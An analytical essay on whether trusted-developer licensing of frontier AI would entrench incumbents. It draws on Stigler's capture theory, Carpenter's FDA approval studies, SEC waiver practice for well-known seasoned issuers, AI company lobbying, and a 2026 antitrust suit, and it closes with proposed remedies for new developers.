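A rule that treats trusted developers more favourably can benefit incumbents for three reasons. A new company has no record, however careful it is. Compliance costs also weigh more on small companies, since a $5 million audit costs 5% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue but only 0.05% for one with $10 billion. And incumbents may persuade officials to choose criteria that suit them. Only the third is regulatory capture, so even an incorruptible regulator would still face the first two problems.

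### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs each customer $5 a year may be worth millions to each of a few producers. The producers then have good reason to hire lobbyists and support helpful politicians, while few customers will take the time to learn about such a small loss. Stigler thought an influential industry would prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new competitors who want a share. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

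Stigler also advised that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" (quoted in Carpenter 2004, *Protection without Capture*). Anyone who followed this advice and found that large companies got faster approvals would conclude that those companies had captured the regulator.

Compliance costs can give incumbents a reason to defend a rule. According to the economist Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter quotes, large companies stopped pressing for changes to an American workplace standard for cotton dust once they had complied, presumably because the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. A frontier developer that has already paid for an audit department might come to see compulsory audits the same way.

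### How a neutral regulator can favour familiar companies

Carpenter, a political scientist, thought Stigler's inference was mistaken. He modelled a drug regulator with no favourites and showed that larger and older companies could still expect faster approvals, even if they were no better than others and had no political influence. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Approving a harmful drug damages the regulator's reputation, and a recall doesn't repair it. The regulator therefore keeps reviewing as long as further evidence is worth the delay.
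2. Further evidence is worth more when the regulator is less sure how dangerous the drug is.
3. Some companies are more careful than others, and the regulator learns how careful a company is from each application it submits.
4. The regulator therefore starts a familiar company's next review with less uncertainty, and tends to finish it sooner.

Carpenter measures uncertainty as a variance. Suppose drugs vary in danger with a variance of 1, and differences between companies add another 1. The regulator's uncertainty about a first-time applicant's drug then starts at 2. After nine approved drugs, its uncertainty about a company has fallen to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so its uncertainty about that company's tenth drug starts at 1.1. The regulator's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is 0.5 for the newcomer's drug and about 0.91 for the familiar company's. If each month of review adds 0.1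 to precision, the regulator needs about four months to become as sure about the newcomer's drug as it was about the familiar company's on the first day, even though nobody distrusts the newcomer.

A regulator can even favor a familiar company with a poor record over an unknown one, up to a point, because it knows roughly how bad the familiar company is and the unknown one might be much worse.

Carpenter found a separate advantage for the first companies to treat a disease. Patients with no treatment press the regulator to hurry, and many stop once they have a drug that works. If the first drug cures 60% of patients, an equally good second drug can cure 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the original group. The regulator gains less than half as much political credit from approving the second drug and can take longer. Large companies often enter new markets first, so they benefit most. But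 if the first drug cures 10% and the second would cure 90%, the second should move faster.

The model doesn't show that capture is rare. A company's political influence can add to both advantages. Carpenter argues that one can't tell from approval times alone which explanation is right.

### The evidence from drug approvals

Before Carpenter built his model, Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied new drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 1992. After controlling for differences between the drugs, she found shorter reviews for companies that were less diversified and spent more of their money on research. Olson's explanation was that reviewers use such characteristics to judge a company's reputation or the quality of its application, and so worry less about approving a bad drug. Larger and more experienced companies also got faster reviews, as did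 foreign-owned ones. Capture theory does not easily explain the result for foreign companies, because American law bars them from giving directly to election campaigns.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) estimated the size of the advantage from 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA never approved. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies and 15% of those from small ones. Reviews were three months shorter for companies with about six more past submissions, and 15 to 18 months shorter for companies with 30 submissions than for companies with one. Familiarity and early entry together explained as much as 70% of the large companies' advantage, and the researchers found no consistent evidence that political influence was a cause.

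That last finding is weaker than the others. The researchers had lobbying figures only from 1997 and 1998 and used them for the whole period, and a measure that crude could easily miss a real effect. A company that has submitted 30 drugs may also write better applications, and counting submissions can't separate that from familiarity. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat every large-company advantage as proof of capture.

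Deadlines may reduce incumbents' advantage. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the agency promised to review the most novel drugs within six months and others within 12. Average review times fell from about 30 months to under 12 within six years (Olson 2002, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*). Among drugs approved in the first three years, a company's size, experience and research spending no longer affected the speed of review, which Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, took as a sign that the reform had made reviews more equal.

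But Carpenter and colleagues found that the advantage of size was almost identical before and after 1992. Olson studied only approved drugs, while they included drugs that the FDA had not approved and showed that leaving these out makes the advantage look less than half as large. *Arbiter of Science*, a study of 839 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, also found faster approval for companies with higher scientific status. The effect grew after a major drug withdrawal. If AI regulators behave similarly, newcomers would be at the greatest disadvantage just after another company's model caused a scandal.

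### Well-known seasoned issuers

American securities law has used size as a substitute for trust since 2005. A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must register the offering with the SEC and usually wait for the agency's staff to clear it. A "well-known seasoned issuer" can sell as soon as it files. It can also talk to investors more freely during an offering and pay its registration fees as it sells securities. To qualify, a company needs at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors, or $1 billion of debt issued in registered offerings, according to the SEC's *Registered Offering Reform*.

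The SEC reasoned that investors already know a good deal about large companies because analysts follow them closely. It never assumed that these companies were more honest. Its reasoning made more sense in 1967, when it introduced short-form registration and investors had to visit a public reading room or order paper copies to see a company's filings.

A company's conduct matters mainly as a reason to take the status away. Posner explains that a company loses it for three years if it violates the laws against securities fraud or becomes subject to certain orders under those laws, even in a settlement. Some criminal convictions have the same effect. But the SEC can waive the loss if the company shows good cause.

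For *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), Roll Call and law professor Urska Velikonja analysed ten years of SEC settlements. In 762 of them, the company or person should have lost this status or access to private fundraising because of the offence. The SEC granted 197 waivers, mostly to large financial companies. JPMorgan Chase settled seven such cases and got a waiver every time. But in 2014 the SEC refused to let Bank of America keep its status after a $16.65 billion settlement over its conduct before the financial crisis, though it let the bank keep raising money privately under a monitor.

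SEC commissioner Stein (2015) objected strongly to this pattern in *Dissenting Statement in the Matter of Deutsche Bank AG, Regarding WKSI*, pointing out that all 12 waivers of this kind since August 2013 had gone to large financial institutions. Deutsche Bank was getting its third in eight years, this time after a subsidiary was convicted of manipulating LIBOR, an interest rate used around the world.

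The count of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because small companies can't hold the status and so never need a waiver to keep it. Knight argued that the large companies' share in the wider figures means little unless we know how many waivers they requested. Some defenders told Roll Call that large companies may also have better compliance departments. According to JD Supra's *WKSI Waivers* (2015), Mary Jo White, then the SEC chair, argued that disqualification was never meant as extra punishment. On her view, a bank that rigged an interest rate might still describe its own finances accurately to investors.

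White's distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply to Deutsche Bank. Stein answered that the manipulation had inflated the bank's profits and so affected its disclosures. The third waiver also suggests that the first two did little to improve the bank's behaviour. Losing the status is a mild penalty. Velikonja told Roll Call that a disqualified company can still raise as much money as it wants, and quite quickly. If the SEC seldom imposes even this penalty on large banks, an AI regulator may well hesitate to demote a leading developer whose customers depend on it, as airlines depend on Boeing.

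### Two reforms that pull in different directions

In September 2025 the SEC resumed considering settlements and waivers together. A company can now withdraw its settlement offer if the SEC refuses the waiver, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Resets Stated Waiver Policy* (2025). This is fair because it lets a company know what it is agreeing to, but it also lets a company bargain over keeping its trusted status if it has good lawyers and can afford a long trial.

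In *Reforming the SEC’s Waiver Process to Support Efficient and Fair Markets*, the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, asked the SEC to write down the factors it considers, to presume in favour of some waivers, and to narrow the conduct that disqualifies a company. SIFMA's *Proposal on Collateral Consequences* (2025) would put the waiver process into a new regulation. Written factors would help everyone, but a presumption in favour of waivers would mainly help companies that already have the status and expect to need one. SIFMA is openly trying to influence the criteria, though lobbying amounts to capture only if the regulator gives way at the public's expense.

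In May 2026 the SEC proposed a change that would help newcomers. It would drop the size thresholds and give most of the privileges to any American company that is listed on a stock exchange and files its reports on time. The SEC no longer sees size as a useful sign that information about a company has spread, because investors can now read any company's filings online (Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, 2026). Companies with recent fraud findings would remain excluded. The SEC would forgive one late report a year if it arrived within seven days.

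Companies would need 12 months of reporting only for the power to sell securities without waiting for SEC staff. The SEC estimates that about 4,203 companies would qualify for most of the privileges and 4,114 for all, so the 12-month requirement would hold back only about 89. Juarez and colleagues think some delay may still protect investors, because newly listed companies are learning how to report. The comment period closed on 27 July, according to White & Case's *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal* (2026), and the plan was still a proposal in late October.

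### How AI developers influence policy

People have suspected AI companies of wanting regulation for their own benefit since at least May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, later accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. But Altman had also told the senators that new rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers from innovating, and in June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act.

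Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, such as by steering attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules or the wrong priorities. The interviews record informed opinion, so they can't show how often companies succeeded. They suggest that keeping out competitors is only one thing developers might want from officials, and perhaps not the main one.

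The companies' lobbying fits this. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, although its costs would have fallen on any challenger that reached the same scale. Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Stigler's theory works best when an industry is united, and frontier developers evidently disagree about regulation.

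A licence could still favour the leading developers without any lobbying. Government testers have spent far more time with models from OpenAI and Anthropic than with those of little-known companies, so they would start with less uncertainty about the leaders' next models. They might also build their tests around the safeguards that those leaders use. If the regulator required every developer to monitor how people use its model after release, a developer that publishes its model's weights couldn't comply, because anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The requirement would suit companies that sell access online. It might also be justified, since nobody can recall published weights, and nobody could tell from the rule's wording which reason had persuaded the regulator.

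### Incumbents as the ones restricted

Leading developers can also be the main targets of government action. In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay one of its own. State laws put their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. Regulators also have more to hold against a well-known company, such as the several hacking incidents Anthropic has disclosed, than against a developer with no products.

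Whether trusted status protects incumbents depends heavily on where newcomers start. Under the three-tier licence, they start below the top tier and have to earn their way up. If the regulator instead trusted every company at first, as Ayres and Braithwaite advise, a newcomer would start level with the best incumbent and ahead of any that had broken the rules. But the regulator can't do this for the most dangerous models, because even a first breach would do too much harm.

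Restricting one incumbent can help another. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks soon after Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic. A regulator could therefore restrict a leading company without helping newcomers.

### The antitrust suit over slowing development

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

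The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and several chief executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one. American antitrust law also generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The developers therefore have a good defence if they only asked Congress to slow everyone down, but not if they privately agreed to slow down together.

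It is also unclear how a slowdown would protect the leaders. If only the four companies slowed down, their competitors would catch up. The plan would protect the leaders only if the government forced everyone else to slow down too, for example through a licence. Either way, subscribers could be worse off because they would wait longer for better models.

Lobbying has weaker protection from antitrust law when a private body writes the rules, as an industry-run AI regulator would. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared that a private association would approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states adopted as law. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held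 that antitrust law could apply. Frontier developers that packed a committee on "trustworthy" AI would risk similar antitrust claims.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better course. Regulators could tell developers that they may share information about a dangerous jailbreak but may not agree on release dates, without exempting their other discussions.

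### Remedies for newcomers

A provisional tier would most directly address new developers' lack of a track record. A new developer could release a model to a limited number of vetted customers, report frequently and move up once the regulator had learned enough. "Emerging growth company" status in American securities law is similar, and Georgiev (2026) describes it as a temporary on-ramp with fixed exit conditions. He criticises a separate SEC proposal because it would make lighter disclosure the permanent default for about 81% of the American companies analysed. An AI regulator should keep the exit conditions, or companies will have little reason to leave the provisional tier. Limiting customer numbers would not prevent theft of the model, so newcomers would need to meet the same security standard as everyone else.

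The regulator could accept audits in place of some of the five years. In the earlier calculation, an audit that gave the regulator as much information about a company as nine approved products would eliminate the newcomer's four-month disadvantage. The SEC's plan to replace size with punctual reporting uses similar reasoning. But a thorough audit is expensive, and the cost would fall hardest on the companies it is meant to help. The regulator could pay the auditors from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, and charge developers in proportion to revenue.

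Publishing the criteria takes little effort and would let a newcomer plan, but it doesn't make the criteria fair. The SEC's $700 million threshold, for example, has always been public and has always excluded small companies. The SEC's "good cause" standard for waivers is vague, and the agency has disclosed the waivers it grants but not those it refuses. An AI regulator should publish both grants and refusals, with reasons, so that a small developer can check whether it got the same treatment as a large one.

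The evidence on expiry and renewal is discouraging. The SEC already reassesses well-known seasoned issuers about once a year, and JPMorgan kept its status through seven serious settlements. Renewal works only if the regulator is willing to refuse it. It would help to require companies to requalify using recent evidence and to end their status automatically if they can't. Even then, frequent renewals add paperwork that large companies can handle more easily than small ones.

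Separate staff might find it easier to refuse a developer, because officials who granted a status may not want to admit a mistake. The SEC's experience shows that formal separation isn't enough. Its enforcement lawyers negotiate settlements while another division handles waivers, yet the two decisions often come out at about the same time. In 2009, JPMorgan got its waiver on the day it settled a bribery case. *Reframing the SEC’s Disqualification Waiver Decision-Making Process To Protect the Public Interest* (Winters, 2026) argues that the SEC should decide each waiver independently on its merits. An AI regulator could apply this by barring its settlement negotiators from making promises about a developer's tier and having a different team decide the tier after the settlement is final.
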